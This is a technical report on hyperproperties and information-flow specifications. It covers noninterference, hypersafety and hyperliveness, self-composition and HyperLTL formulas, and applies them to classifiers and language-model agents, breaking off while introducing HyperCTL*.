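# Hyperproperties and information-flow specifications for AI systems

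## Why some requirements can only be judged by comparing runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on how several executions of a computer system relate to one another. Most requirements in software engineering concern each execution on its own. For example, the requirement "Never send an email after opening the payroll file" is violated by any single execution in which the system opens the file and then sends an email. The requirement "The contents of the payroll file make no difference to the emails" is a hyperproperty, because showing a violation requires comparing two executions with different file contents and finding that the emails differ as a result.

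Computer security researchers began trying in the 1970s to state formally that a system keeps a secret, but the definitions that worked for systems doing one thing at a time proved hard to extend to distributed ones. Rushby (2001), in *Security Requirements Specifications*, attributed the difficulty to the fact that "security is not a property!" In the technical vocabulary, a property was a set of executions. Rushby pointed out that nobody can tell whether information flowed from A to B in a given execution without knowing whether some other execution looks the same to B although A is absent from it. The question is counterfactual, like asking whether a driver would have crashed at a lower speed, and Rushby suspected that this makes such requirements inherently awkward to specify in any notation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such requirements,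 which they had named hyperproperties a year earlier.

### Runs, trace properties and hyperproperties

A run, or trace, is one execution of a system, recorded as the sequence of its states or of its inputs and outputs. Clarkson and Schneider make every run infinite by having a stopped program repeat its last state forever, though small examples can omit the repeated states. A system is defined as the set T of all the runs it can produce, so two systems with the same runs count as the same system even if their source code or hardware differs.

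A trace property is a requirement that each run satisfies or violates on its own. Formally, it is the set P of acceptable runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. Clarkson and Schneider give three examples from security: the system never writes to the network after reading a file, every operation stays within the requester's rights, and every request eventually gets a response.

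A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Formally, it is a set H of sets of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies it when T ∈ H. H is therefore a list of the acceptable systems. Any yes-or-no question about a set of runs defines such a list, so within this model every requirement on behaviour is a hyperproperty. This includes trace properties. A trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P, and exactly the same systems satisfy both. The interesting requirements are those that don't correspond to any trace property.

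A requirement that fails either of two tests is not a trace property, so it cannot be judged one run at a time. The first test is based on removing runs. If a system satisfies a trace property, so does any system with only some of those runs, because removing runs cannot introduce a bad one. The second is based on combining them. If two systems satisfy a trace property, so does the system that pools their runs.

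Mean response time fails the first, and it has nothing to do with secrecy. Suppose a service must answer within one second on average over all its runs. A system with a single run, in which one request waits three seconds, breaks the rule. Now add four runs with waits of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. The mean falls to 0.88 seconds and the system passes, although the slow run is still there, exactly as slow as before. Whether that run is acceptable depends on its company. Had the contract limited the mean within each run, it would have been a trace property. (The definition in *Hyperproperties* averages over the set of response times and ignores how often each run occurs, which a real service contract presumably would not.)

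### High, low and noninterference

Security requirements specify who may see what by labeling data high if it is secret and low if the observer may see it. Real systems often have more than two levels, but two are enough to explain the ideas. Two states are low-equivalent when they have the same low parts. If a state pairs a secret word with a public number, the observer can tell ("dawn", 3) from ("dusk", 4) but not from ("dusk", 3). The same labels also serve for integrity, the protection of data against corruption. In that case, high data is untrusted, low data must stay trustworthy, and the concern is that high data might influence low data.

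Noninterference is the requirement that high inputs make no difference to low observations. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated it for a machine on which several users issue commands. Each command changes the machine's state in a fixed way, and the state determines what each user sees. Take any sequence w of commands from any users, and strike out every command that came from a group G. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ if this deletion never changes what a member of G′ sees:

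out(w, u) = out(w without G's commands, u), for every w and every user u in G′.

The condition is stronger than it may look. Suppose a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, write, modify and delete it must not interfere with user u. Then the machine must keep reporting to u that the file does not exist, even after somebody has created it. An "access denied" message would reveal that the file had been created.

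Striking out commands and replaying the rest makes sense only if the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same commands always produce the same outputs. Multithreaded programs are not deterministic in this sense, because the scheduler decides the order in which threads run. One repair is to require only that the same public outcomes be possible whatever the secret is. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, give a program that meets this requirement but can still leak the secret. It runs three threads concurrently. One sets a public variable to true, another sets it to false, and the third copies a secret bit into it. Both final values are possible whatever the secret is, but if the scheduler tends to run the copying thread last, the public variable usually ends up holding the secret.

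They adopt a stricter requirement that others had already proposed, observational determinism, under which any two runs with the same low inputs must look the same to the low observer. In terms of sets, for all runs t and t′ in T, if t and t′ begin in low-equivalent states, then they are low-equivalent throughout. The three-thread program fails this requirement because the public variable can end up true in one run and false in another.

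This standard is so demanding that the program would fail even without the copying thread, although the remaining code never mentions a secret. Zdancewic and Myers defend this result because which of the two writes happens last may depend on the state of the processor's cache, and another program on the same machine may have changed that state according to a secret. Clarkson and Schneider are more tolerant of visible randomness, which is harmless if secrets cannot influence the scheduler. Generalized noninterference allows such randomness, requiring that any high inputs be compatible with any low behaviour the system shows.

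### Two bits are enough

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently clever trace property could still capture confidentiality. A system with a one-bit secret and a one-bit output rules this out. Write each run as a pair (secret, output), where the observer sees only the output, and consider three systems:

- A = {(0,0), (1,0)}, which always outputs 0
- B = {(0,1), (1,1)}, which always outputs 1
- C = {(0,0), (1,1)}, which outputs the secret

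A and B are secure by any reasonable standard because their outputs are constant, while C reveals the secret completely. Suppose that some trace property P expresses confidentiality. P must allow A, so it contains (0,0) and (1,0), and it must allow B, so it also contains (0,1) and (1,1). P then contains all four possible runs, so C ⊆ P. Any trace property that accepts both secure systems therefore accepts the leaking one.

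The argument holds however P is written and whoever checks it. Every run of C is also a run of A or of B, so no single run of C is bad. C is wrong because it combines (0,0) with (1,1), and observational determinism is defined by comparing such pairs of runs.

The two definitions give different results for the pooled system D, which has all four runs. D may output either bit whatever the secret is, so it fails observational determinism but meets the "same possible outcomes" standard. Yet C is D with two runs removed. Clarkson and Schneider use nearly the same example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, to warn about the common practice of starting with a loose specification and narrowing the choices step by step until it becomes a working program. Each step removes runs. This is safe for trace properties and observational determinism, because a smaller set contains no new runs or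 pairs of runs, but it can turn a system that meets the looser standard into one that prints the secret.

Practice relies heavily on enforcing trace properties that are stricter than the real requirement. For example, "always output 0" is a trace property, and every system that obeys it is secure. Its only drawback is that it also rules out B, which was harmless. Rushby calls such rules the "shadows" of the real requirement. A mechanism that monitors a running system can observe only the current run, so it can enforce only a shadow. Rushby still wanted the real requirement written down first, so that the enforced rule could be proved to imply it.

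### AI systems as sets of runs

None of this depends on what a system is made of, so it applies to machine learning once a run is defined. A classifier's run has one step, from an input x to an output f(x), and the system is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties, 2024) also records every layer's inputs and outputs, but in a deterministic network the input x determines all these values, so there is still one run per input.

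The two kinds of requirement differ in what counts as a counterexample. Local robustness requires that every slightly altered version of one particular photograph, which the network labels "stop sign", get the same label. Because the photograph and its label are fixed in advance, one altered image with another label refutes the requirement, so it is a trace property. If the requirement must hold around every image, no reference is fixed, and a counterexample is a pair of images. *CertiFair* (2022) makes the same distinction for fairness, where a search for a violation must compare outputs across pairs of inputs.

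Noninterference also translates directly. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, splits the input coordinates into public and secret ones and requires that N(x) = N(x′) whenever x and x′ agree on the public ones. Wurm calls this exact version the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will violate it, typically by a margin far too small to matter. People want the output not to depend *appreciably* on the secret. Specifying that requires a measure of distance between outputs, and the resulting property is harder to decide.

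An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, has longer runs. *Soteria* (2026) records a run as a finite sequence of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. One of its example rules requires, in part, that for every call that cancels a reservation there is a call that retrieves one. Both quantifiers range over calls within a single run, so the rule is still a trace property, however elaborate the formula. A requirement falls outside that class only if it quantifies over runs.

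*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes a table of specifications for agents. Most apply to single runs, such as authenticating the customer before retrieving an order or not using a permission after it is withdrawn. One entry requires the output to be independent of the content of a source marked as potential junk. Barke and Murali class this as a hyperproperty and suggest writing it in HyperLTL, a temporal logic that quantifies over runs. They had not found the requirement stated in those words in earlier work on agent reliability, but they regard it as a natural extension of that work. The table also has a rule that no external message may derive from a confidential source. If "derive" covers only copied or paraphrased content, this rule is weaker than requiring messages to be independent of the source, because an agent could obey it and still leak a bit by sending a harmless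 greeting when the confidential file contains a yes and staying silent when it contains a no.

Barke and Murali point out that someone has to choose how to record an agent's run, a complication that does not arise with a classifier. Suppose that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between, and that a parent agent hands a resource to a sub-agent. One log may place the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, and another may place it after the sub-agent finishes. Both logs describe the same execution, but only one satisfies the rule. Any verdict on a set of runs therefore depends on how the runs were recorded.

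Language models usually draw their replies at random, so the same starting point leads to many runs with different probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs that call language models, defines the probability of a run as the product of the probabilities of its replies. Suppose a model answers "1" with probability 0.3 and "0" otherwise. If a program calls it twice, the runs "1, 0" and "0, 1" each have probability 0.21, so the probability of getting exactly one "1" is 0.42.

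For a probabilistic system, knowing which runs are possible is not enough to tell whether it leaks a secret. Suppose an assistant says "yes" nine times in ten when the secret is 1 and one time in ten when it is 0. Both answers are possible in both cases, but an observer can learn a great deal from a single answer. We therefore have to compare the distributions of answers for the two secrets. The hyperproperty framework still applies, because Clarkson and Schneider show how to write the transition probabilities into the states, so that a probabilistic system is again a set of runs.

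The requirements that people most often want from AI systems mostly have the same form as observational determinism. If two runs match on some of their inputs, then some of their outputs must agree. Families of requirements differ in which inputs must match and how closely the outputs must agree.

- Privacy: an assistant's reply to a stranger is the same whatever is in its owner's mailbox.
- Fairness: two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. A broader version, which appears in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), puts all similar inputs in the same class.
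- Robustness: two photographs that differ by a little noise get the same label. Engineers asked this of control systems long before anyone asked it of neural networks, and Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, cites it as a hyperproperty that many disciplines have studied.
- Reproducibility: the same request, sent twice, gets the same answer. An agent that samples its replies gives no such guarantee, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that two runs from the same state may differ in meaning as well as in wording.

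## Hypersafety, k-safety and hyperliveness

Two runs are enough to show that a loan model treats men and women differently, or that an assistant's replies depend on its owner's mailbox. For some other requirements, no number of recorded runs can show a violation. A system violates generalized noninterference when it lacks a certain run, and an observer who has not seen that run cannot tell whether the system lacks it or just hasn't produced it yet. Clarkson and Schneider classify hyperproperties by whether recorded runs can show a violation, a distinction they carry over from the theory of single runs.

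### Safety and liveness of a single run

A safety property rules out a bad thing, and a liveness property requires a good thing. Alpern and Schneider gave the exact definitions in the 1980s.

Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. "Never send an email after opening the payroll file" is a safety property because once the email has gone out, the recording up to that moment proves the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every run t outside P has a finite beginning m such that no run starting with m is in P.

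"Every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it. Even if a request has waited for an hour, the response may still come in the next minute. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite run can be extended to an infinite run in P.

Safety and liveness require different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad thing. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and cannot fall forever. Every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two methods together cover all trace properties. For example, "every request gets exactly one response" combines "never respond twice" with "eventually respond".

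### Hypersafety

Clarkson and Schneider lift both definitions by replacing the finite run with a finite set of finite runs, which they call an observation. A tester who watches a system for a while, restarts it and watches again has, at any moment, a finite set of partial recordings. An observation M fits a system T, written M ≤ T, when every recording in M is the beginning of some run in T. T may also have runs that the tester has never seen, so an observation is evidence of what the system can do, but never of what it cannot do. Clarkson and Schneider considered definitions under which an observation also records what the system cannot do, but rejected them because nobody testing a black box could make such an observation.

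A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if, for every set of runs T,

T ∉ H ⟹ there is an observation M such that M ≤ T and, for every T′, M ≤ T′ ⟹ T′ ∉ H.

Here T is a system that violates the requirement H, and M is the recorded evidence against it, which *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) calls a bad prefix. T′ is any system that could have produced M. The last part of the formula means that all such systems violate H, so a tester who has M can reject the system without knowing anything else about it.

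Observational determinism is hypersafety because any violation shows up in a pair of finite traces that start in low-equivalent states and later look different to the low observer. Extending these traces or adding others cannot remove the difference.

When inputs keep arriving during a run, whether observational determinism is hypersafety depends on its exact wording. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* formalizes it as a condition on whole runs, requiring any two runs that agree on the observable inputs at every step to agree on the observable outputs at every step. Suppose two recordings have had the same inputs for ten steps but different outputs at step five. If the inputs differ at step eleven, the condition no longer applies to this pair, so the earlier difference in outputs does not violate it. This version is therefore not hypersafety. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*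 (2020) instead requires outputs to agree for as long as the inputs have agreed, so the difference at step five is a violation whatever inputs follow.

### Counting the runs in a violation

A hyperproperty is k-safety if it meets the definition of hypersafety with the extra condition |M| ≤ k, so any violation can be shown with at most k recordings. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties, and observational determinism is 2-safety.

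Clarkson and Schneider illustrate larger values of k with secret sharing, in which a system splits a secret into k shares that are all needed to reconstruct it. The system may output shares, but its runs taken together must not output all k. Suppose k = 3 and a faulty system has three runs, each of which outputs a different share. Proving the violation requires recordings of all three runs, because a correct system could produce any two of them and never output the third share. The requirement is therefore 3-safety but not 2-safety.

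Now suppose that the system must obey this rule for secrets split into any number of shares. Whenever it breaks the rule, it does so for some particular k, and k recordings are enough to show it, so the combined requirement is still hypersafety. But it is not k-safety for any k. If someone proposes a limit of 100 recordings, a system that outputs the 101 shares of one secret in 101 separate runs escapes it. (Clarkson and Schneider's formula for the combined requirement has a union sign, but a system that must obey the rule for every k has to be in the intersection.)

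Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hypersafety requirement can be written as a possibly infinite list of conditions, each offering a finite choice among ordinary safety properties. Observational determinism, for example, gives one condition for each pair of finite recordings that would together violate it. The system must either never produce the first recording or never produce the second, and each of these alternatives is a safety property. For k-safety, no condition needs more than k alternatives.

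### Hyperliveness

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if

for every observation M there is a set of runs T such that M ≤ T and T ∈ H.

In other words, whatever the tester has recorded so far, some system that satisfies the requirement could have produced it.

Generalized noninterference is the standard example of hyperliveness. It requires that for any two runs of the system, there is a third with the high inputs of the first and the low behaviour of the second (the inputs and outputs that the low observer sees). The low observer of such a system cannot rule out any of the high inputs that the system ever receives. A tester might record one run with secret 0 and output 0, and another with secret 1 and output 1. These runs suggest that the system prints its secret, but it satisfies the requirement if it also has runs in which secret 0 goes with output 1 and secret 1 with output 0. Since the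 tester can never exclude these missing combinations, testing alone cannot refute generalized noninterference.

The same argument applies to all possibilistic security requirements, which require every low observation to be compatible with a large enough set of secrets. Each requirement corresponds to a rule for adding runs to a system. Applying the rule to the runs recorded so far produces a system that satisfies the requirement, so all of these requirements are hyperliveness properties.

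Hyperliveness also includes requirements unrelated to secrecy. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness, because enough fast runs will bring down any mean, whereas a limit on the longest response time is an ordinary safety property. The requirement that a program be able to terminate from every starting state, even if it doesn't always do so, is also hyperliveness. A cap on the number of bits that leak over any series of experiments is hypersafety, but a requirement that the system's channel capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably transmit information, have a particular value is hyperliveness, because later behaviour can always change the rate. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) classifies requirements on several other measures of leakage as hyperliveness.

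Even observational determinism is hyperliveness in the version that compares whole input streams. Any recordings can be extended so that each one continues with different inputs from all the others. No two of the resulting runs have the same inputs throughout, so the requirement holds trivially. The name of a requirement is therefore not always enough to tell which class it belongs to.

### Every hyperproperty is an intersection of the two

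Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness requirement, and their proof constructs both.

- Safe(H) contains every system whose observations could all still come from a system that satisfies H.
- Live(H) contains every system that satisfies H, together with every system outside Safe(H).

A system in both Safe(H) and Live(H) must satisfy H, because every member of Live(H) that violates H is outside Safe(H). Conversely, any system that satisfies H is in both sets. Safe(H) is hypersafety because any system outside it can produce an observation that is incompatible with H, and every other system that can produce that observation is also outside Safe(H). Live(H) is hyperliveness because every observation can come from some system in Live(H). If a system that satisfies H can produce the observation, that system is in Live(H).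 If no such system can, every system that produces it is outside Safe(H) and therefore in Live(H).

The only hyperproperty in both hypersafety and hyperliveness is the trivial one that every system satisfies. Many requirements are in neither class, such as the requirement that a medical records system both keep records confidential, in the sense of observational determinism, and eventually notify patients when somebody opens their records.

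A less obvious case concerns programs that leak by hanging. Suppose that a program loops forever if the secret is 1 and prints "done" if it is 0. Progress-insensitive noninterference tolerates this leak, since it lets one of two runs fall silent early as long as the visible events agree up to that point. Progress-sensitive noninterference forbids it. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, shows that the stricter requirement is exactly the tolerant one plus a condition called leakage-free progress, under which the events seen so far must determine whether another one follows. Cecchetti classifies the tolerant requirement as hypersafety and the extra condition as hyperliveness. Silence never proves that a program has hung, because it might print something at the next step. (Cecchetti proved the decomposition in the Rocq proof assistant, but argued for the classification only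 informally.)

A requirement that compares a fixed number of runs is not always k-safety. Cecchetti gives a counterexample that compares four runs. It concerns programs that release some secrets on purpose, and it forbids an attacker from influencing what they release. The four runs combine two secrets with two attacks, and the second attack may expose the difference between the secrets only if the first one does. Suppose that the outputs differ under the second attack, while both runs under the first attack have so far printed nothing. This does not yet prove a violation, because one of the runs under the first attack may still print something that distinguishes the secrets, and then the leak under the second attack is allowed.

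### Self-composition

The practical value of k-safety is that it reduces to ordinary safety. Run k copies of a system S side by side and call the combined system Sᵏ. Each state of Sᵏ is a list of k states of S, and each of its runs consists of k runs of S in step with one another. For k = 2, the runs are

(t[0], t′[0]), (t[1], t′[1]), (t[2], t′[2]), …

for every t and t′ in S, where t[i] is the state of run t at step i. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every k-safety hyperproperty H there is an ordinary safety property P such that S satisfies H exactly when Sᵏ satisfies P. To construct P, they combine the recordings in each piece of evidence against H into one recording of Sᵏ, and forbid every run of Sᵏ that begins with such a recording. Observational determinism then becomes "if the first pair of states is low-equivalent, so is every later pair". This is a requirement on one run of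 the combined system, so an invariant can prove it.

The theorem generalizes earlier results about pairs of runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, apply the idea to the program text, in work that they first presented in 2004. They write the program twice, rename the variables in the second copy and check a single property of the result. Consider a program with a secret variable h and a public variable l, where the observer sees l only before the program starts and after it ends:

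```
t := h
l := l + t
l := l - t
```

The secret enters l on the second line and leaves it on the third. A type system, the more common tool for this job, would usually reject the program because of the second line, even though the final value of l does not depend on h. The self-composed program is:

```
t  := h
l  := l + t
l  := l - t
t' := h'
l' := l' + t'
l' := l' - t'
```

The program is secure if l = l′ at the start guarantees l = l′ at the end, whatever h and h′ are. After three lines, l is back at its original value. The second copy shares no variables with the first, so it does not change l, and after six lines l′ is also back at its original value. Both variables end with the values they started with, so the program is secure.

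Suppose the programmer wrote `l := l - 3` on the third line by mistake, and the combined run starts with l = l′ = 5, h = 3 and h′ = 8. In the first copy, l goes from 5 to 8 and back to 5, as in the correct program. In the second copy, l′ goes from 5 to 13 and then to 10. The combined run ends with l ≠ l′, and it contains both runs needed to show the leak.

Running the copies one after the other can miss violations. If the first copy never finishes, the combined program never reaches the end, and the property holds trivially. If the copies run side by side, their outputs can be compared at every step, including those a program produces before it hangs. In either arrangement, each extra copy multiplies the number of states to check.

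The theorem also needs a fixed k, so it does not cover the secret-sharing rule when the number of shares has no fixed limit. It does not cover generalized noninterference either, because putting runs side by side can show that a third run exists but not that one is missing. Clarkson and Schneider left open whether general proof methods exist for these cases.

### Which requirements survive the removal of runs

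Refinement narrows a loose specification by removing runs, which can make a secure system insecure. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. Refinement can remove the first two options, which made the system secure, and leave a system that always outputs the secret.

The requirements that survive are the subset-closed ones, meaning that if T satisfies H, so does every T′ ⊆ T. All hypersafety requirements are subset-closed. Suppose H is hypersafety and some T′ ⊆ T violates it. Then there is an observation M of T′ that proves the violation. Every recording in M is the beginning of a run in T′, and that run is also in T, so M is an observation of T as well. Therefore T also violates H.

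This also gives a quick test for requirements that are not hypersafety. A system can satisfy generalized noninterference if it contains runs t₁, t₂ and the mixed runs that the property requires, while the system with only t₁ and t₂ fails. Generalized noninterference is therefore not subset-closed, so it cannot be hypersafety.

Some requirements outside hypersafety also survive. One is "every request eventually gets a response", since all trace properties survive. Another is progress-sensitive noninterference, which Cecchetti notes is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

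When a definition applies only to certain systems, the guarantee covers a refinement only if the result is still one of those systems. Clarkson and Schneider show that perfect secrecy, under which every message produces the same distribution of ciphertexts, is hypersafety if only encryption schemes with finitely many keys are considered. But refinement can still break it. For example, suppose a scheme encrypts one bit by flipping it if a random key bit is 1, so the ciphertext is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. If a programmer deletes the runs with key 1, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the result is not an encryption scheme and the guarantee does not apply to it. The obvious repair is to use key 0 every time, which makes the ciphertext identical to the message.

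## HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, temporal logics that quantify over runs

To check a requirement automatically, a program needs it in a formal language. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced two such languages, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*. Researchers already had specialized verification techniques for particular hyperproperties, but a general language allows one tool to accept many different requirements. Both logics extend older temporal logics that engineers already used to specify single runs.

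### Temporal operators

HyperLTL builds on linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. An LTL formula describes one infinite run. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, facts such as "the file is open" that are true or false at each step. Four operators relate the steps to one another:

- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
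- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.

There is also a weak until, p W q, which allows q never to become true as long as p then stays true forever.

"Never send an email after opening the payroll file" becomes G (open → G ¬email), and "every request eventually gets a response" becomes G (request → F response). A system satisfies an LTL formula when each of its runs does, so LTL can express only trace properties.

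### Naming the runs

HyperLTL adds names for runs. A formula begins with a list of quantifiers, each of which is either ∀π ("for all runs π") or ∃π ("there is a run π"). An LTL formula follows, in which every proposition carries the name of a run. For example, o_π means that o is true in run π. The full grammar is:

```
φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ
ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ
```

The remaining operators are abbreviations. F ψ stands for true U ψ, G ψ for ¬F ¬ψ, and ψ₁ W ψ₂ for (ψ₁ U ψ₂) ∨ G ψ₁.

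Whether a formula holds depends on the system's set of runs T, the current step i, and an assignment Π that records which run each name stands for. We write T, Π, i ⊨ φ when φ holds:

```
T, Π, i ⊨ a_π       iff  a is true at step i of the run Π(π)
T, Π, i ⊨ ¬ψ        iff  T, Π, i ⊨ ψ does not hold
T, Π, i ⊨ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂   iff  T, Π, i ⊨ ψ₁ and T, Π, i ⊨ ψ₂
T, Π, i ⊨ X ψ       iff  T, Π, i+1 ⊨ ψ
T, Π, i ⊨ ψ₁ U ψ₂   iff  T, Π, k ⊨ ψ₂ for some k ≥ i,
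                         and T, Π, j ⊨ ψ₁ whenever i ≤ j < k
T, Π, i ⊨ ∃π. φ     iff  T, Π[π→t], i ⊨ φ for some run t in T
T, Π, i ⊨ ∀π. φ     iff  T, Π[π→t], i ⊨ φ for every run t in T
```

Here Π[π→t] is the assignment Π changed so that the name π stands for the run t. A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0 with no names assigned.

An LTL formula corresponds to a HyperLTL formula with a single ∀ in front. Replacing the ∀ with ∃ lets the formula express requirements that are not trace properties. For example, ∃π. F done_π requires that at least one run finish. A system that satisfies this formula can violate it once the only run that finishes is removed, which cannot happen with a trace property because removing runs preserves it.

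The order of the quantifiers matters. Every system satisfies ∀π. ∃π′. G (o_π ↔ o_π′), because π′ can be the same run as π. With the quantifiers swapped, ∃π′. ∀π. G (o_π ↔ o_π′) requires a single run whose outputs match those of every other run, so all runs must have the same outputs.

Some tools allow richer comparisons than equality of single bits. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025) describes a checker for Petri nets, models of concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. The checker's formulas can compare weighted sums of token counts across several runs.

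### The standard security formulas

Let h be a secret input bit, l a public input bit and o an output bit that the observer sees. In his survey, Finkbeiner writes observational determinism as

```
∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)
```

In words: for all runs π and π′, if the public inputs agree at the first step, the outputs agree at every step.

For inputs that keep arriving, writing G (l_π ↔ l_π′) before the arrow gives the hyperliveness version, which compares whole input streams. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013), in *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties*, use the weak until to write the hypersafety version:

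```
∀π. ∀π′. (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′)
```

The outputs must agree until the public inputs differ, and from then on they may differ. We can also permit deliberate disclosure by adding an alternative condition to the right side of the weak until, such as "the user has logged in". The weak until requires nothing more once either condition has been met, so this formula lets the outputs keep differing even after the user logs out.

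A password checker also has to disclose something, namely whether the password was correct. Clarkson and colleagues consider a system that reads a password at the first step and reveals at the next whether it was correct, which the proposition pw records. They add the result of the check to the conditions under which two runs must look the same:

```
∀π. ∀π′. ((l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ X (pw_π ↔ pw_π′)) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)
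```

Two runs with the same public input must look alike if both use wrong passwords, but they may look different if only one does.

Noninference, a requirement that John McLean studied in the 1990s, needs both quantifiers. It requires that replacing all secret inputs with a dummy value leave the observer's view unchanged. With 0 (false) as the dummy value, the formula is

```
∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))
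```

The formula means that for every run π there is a run π′ whose secret input is always 0 and which looks the same as π to the observer.

Generalized noninterference has three names:

```
∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″))
```

In words, for all runs π and π′, there is a run π″ that has, at every step, the secret input of π and the public input and output of π′.

### Evaluating the formulas by hand

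The one-bit systems from the beginning of the report are small enough to check by hand. Each run repeats a single pair (secret, output) forever. The systems have no public input, so we can omit the parts of the formulas that mention l.

The system that outputs its secret, {(0,0), (1,1)}, violates observational determinism because its two runs have different outputs. It also violates noninference, because although (0,0) can serve as its own π′, (1,1) requires a run with secret 0 and output 1, which the system lacks. Generalized noninterference fails because when π is (0,0) and π′ is (1,1), π″ would have to be that same missing run, (0,1).

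If (0,1) is added, noninference holds because each output can occur with secret 0. Generalized noninterference still fails because (1,0) is missing, and the system still leaks because an observer who sees output 0 knows that the secret is 0. Noninference guarantees only that the observer can never rule out the dummy value 0. That is enough if 0 means that nothing secret happened and only secret activity needs hiding, but not if the secret is, say, a medical test result.

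Finally, adding (1,0) makes all four runs possible. Generalized noninterference now holds because every secret occurs with every output. Observational determinism still fails because (0,0) and (0,1) have different outputs, and adding more runs cannot make it hold. The table also includes the system that always outputs 0.

| Runs of the system | Observational determinism | Noninference | Generalized noninterference |
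|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0) | holds | holds | holds |
| (0,0), (1,1) | fails | fails | fails |
| (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) | fails | holds | fails |
| (0,0), (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) | fails | holds | holds |

The quantifiers also affect whether a requirement still holds after some runs are removed. A formula with only ∀ always still holds, but a formula with ∃ may fail because it requires a particular kind of run, which may have been removed.

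Replacing "the same secret as π" with a looser condition gives a much weaker requirement. *OmegaHyper* (2026), which presents a tool for checking HyperLTL formulas, gives the example of a multithreaded program with a secret PIN. For every run in which the scheduler keeps giving each thread a turn, there must be a run with a different PIN that ends with the same public result. This prevents an observer from being certain of the PIN. But one alternative PIN is enough, so a program can satisfy the requirement even if its result narrows ten thousand possible PINs down to two.

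### An example from coding theory

HyperLTL also applies beyond secrecy, for example to error-correcting codes. Such a code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits flip in transit. The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of positions in which they differ. If every two distinct code words are at least d apart, a decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

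Let i be the encoder's input and o its output. The requirement that different inputs give code words at least d apart is

```
∀π. ∀π′. F ¬(i_π ↔ i_π′) → ¬Ham(d−1, π, π′)
```

where Ham(d, π, π′) means that the outputs differ in at most d positions. Its definition is recursive:

```
Ham(−1, π, π′) = false
Ham(d, π, π′)  = (o_π ↔ o_π′) W (¬(o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ X Ham(d−1, π, π′))
```

Either the outputs agree forever, or they agree up to some first difference and have at most d − 1 differences after it.

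Suppose an encoder sends one bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, and then outputs 0 forever. To check that the code has a distance of 3, we evaluate Ham(2) on the two runs. The difference at the first position reduces it to Ham(1), and the difference at the second reduces it to Ham(0), which allows no more differences. The third position also differs, so Ham(2) is false and the code passes. The code can therefore correct one error. A receiver who gets 010 decodes it as 0, because 010 is one flip from 000 and two from 111. A distance of 4 would require Ham(3) to be false, but the runs differ in only three positions, so the code fails that check.

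Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that the formula does not include the length of the code words, so it can be used to compare different kinds of codes. The formula compares a fixed number of runs but, like Cecchetti's four-run requirement, is not k-safety, because an encoder that never stops may still add the missing differences. A formula with k ∀ quantifiers and no ∃ is k-safety if the part after the quantifiers is a safety property.

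### HyperCTL*: choosing new runs along the way

A HyperLTL formula fixes all its runs before the first step, but some requirements concern the possibilities that remain open later in a run. For example, "it is always possible to shut the system down" means that at every step of every run, some continuation leads to a shutdown.

An older logic, CTL*, can express this. Its quantifiers A ("on every continuation from here") and E ("on some continuation from here") may appear inside temporal operators, so the shutdown requirement can be written as A G E F off. But CTL* has no names for runs, and each new quantifier replaces the run chosen before it. In A A φ, φ can refer only to the second run, so it cannot compare the two.

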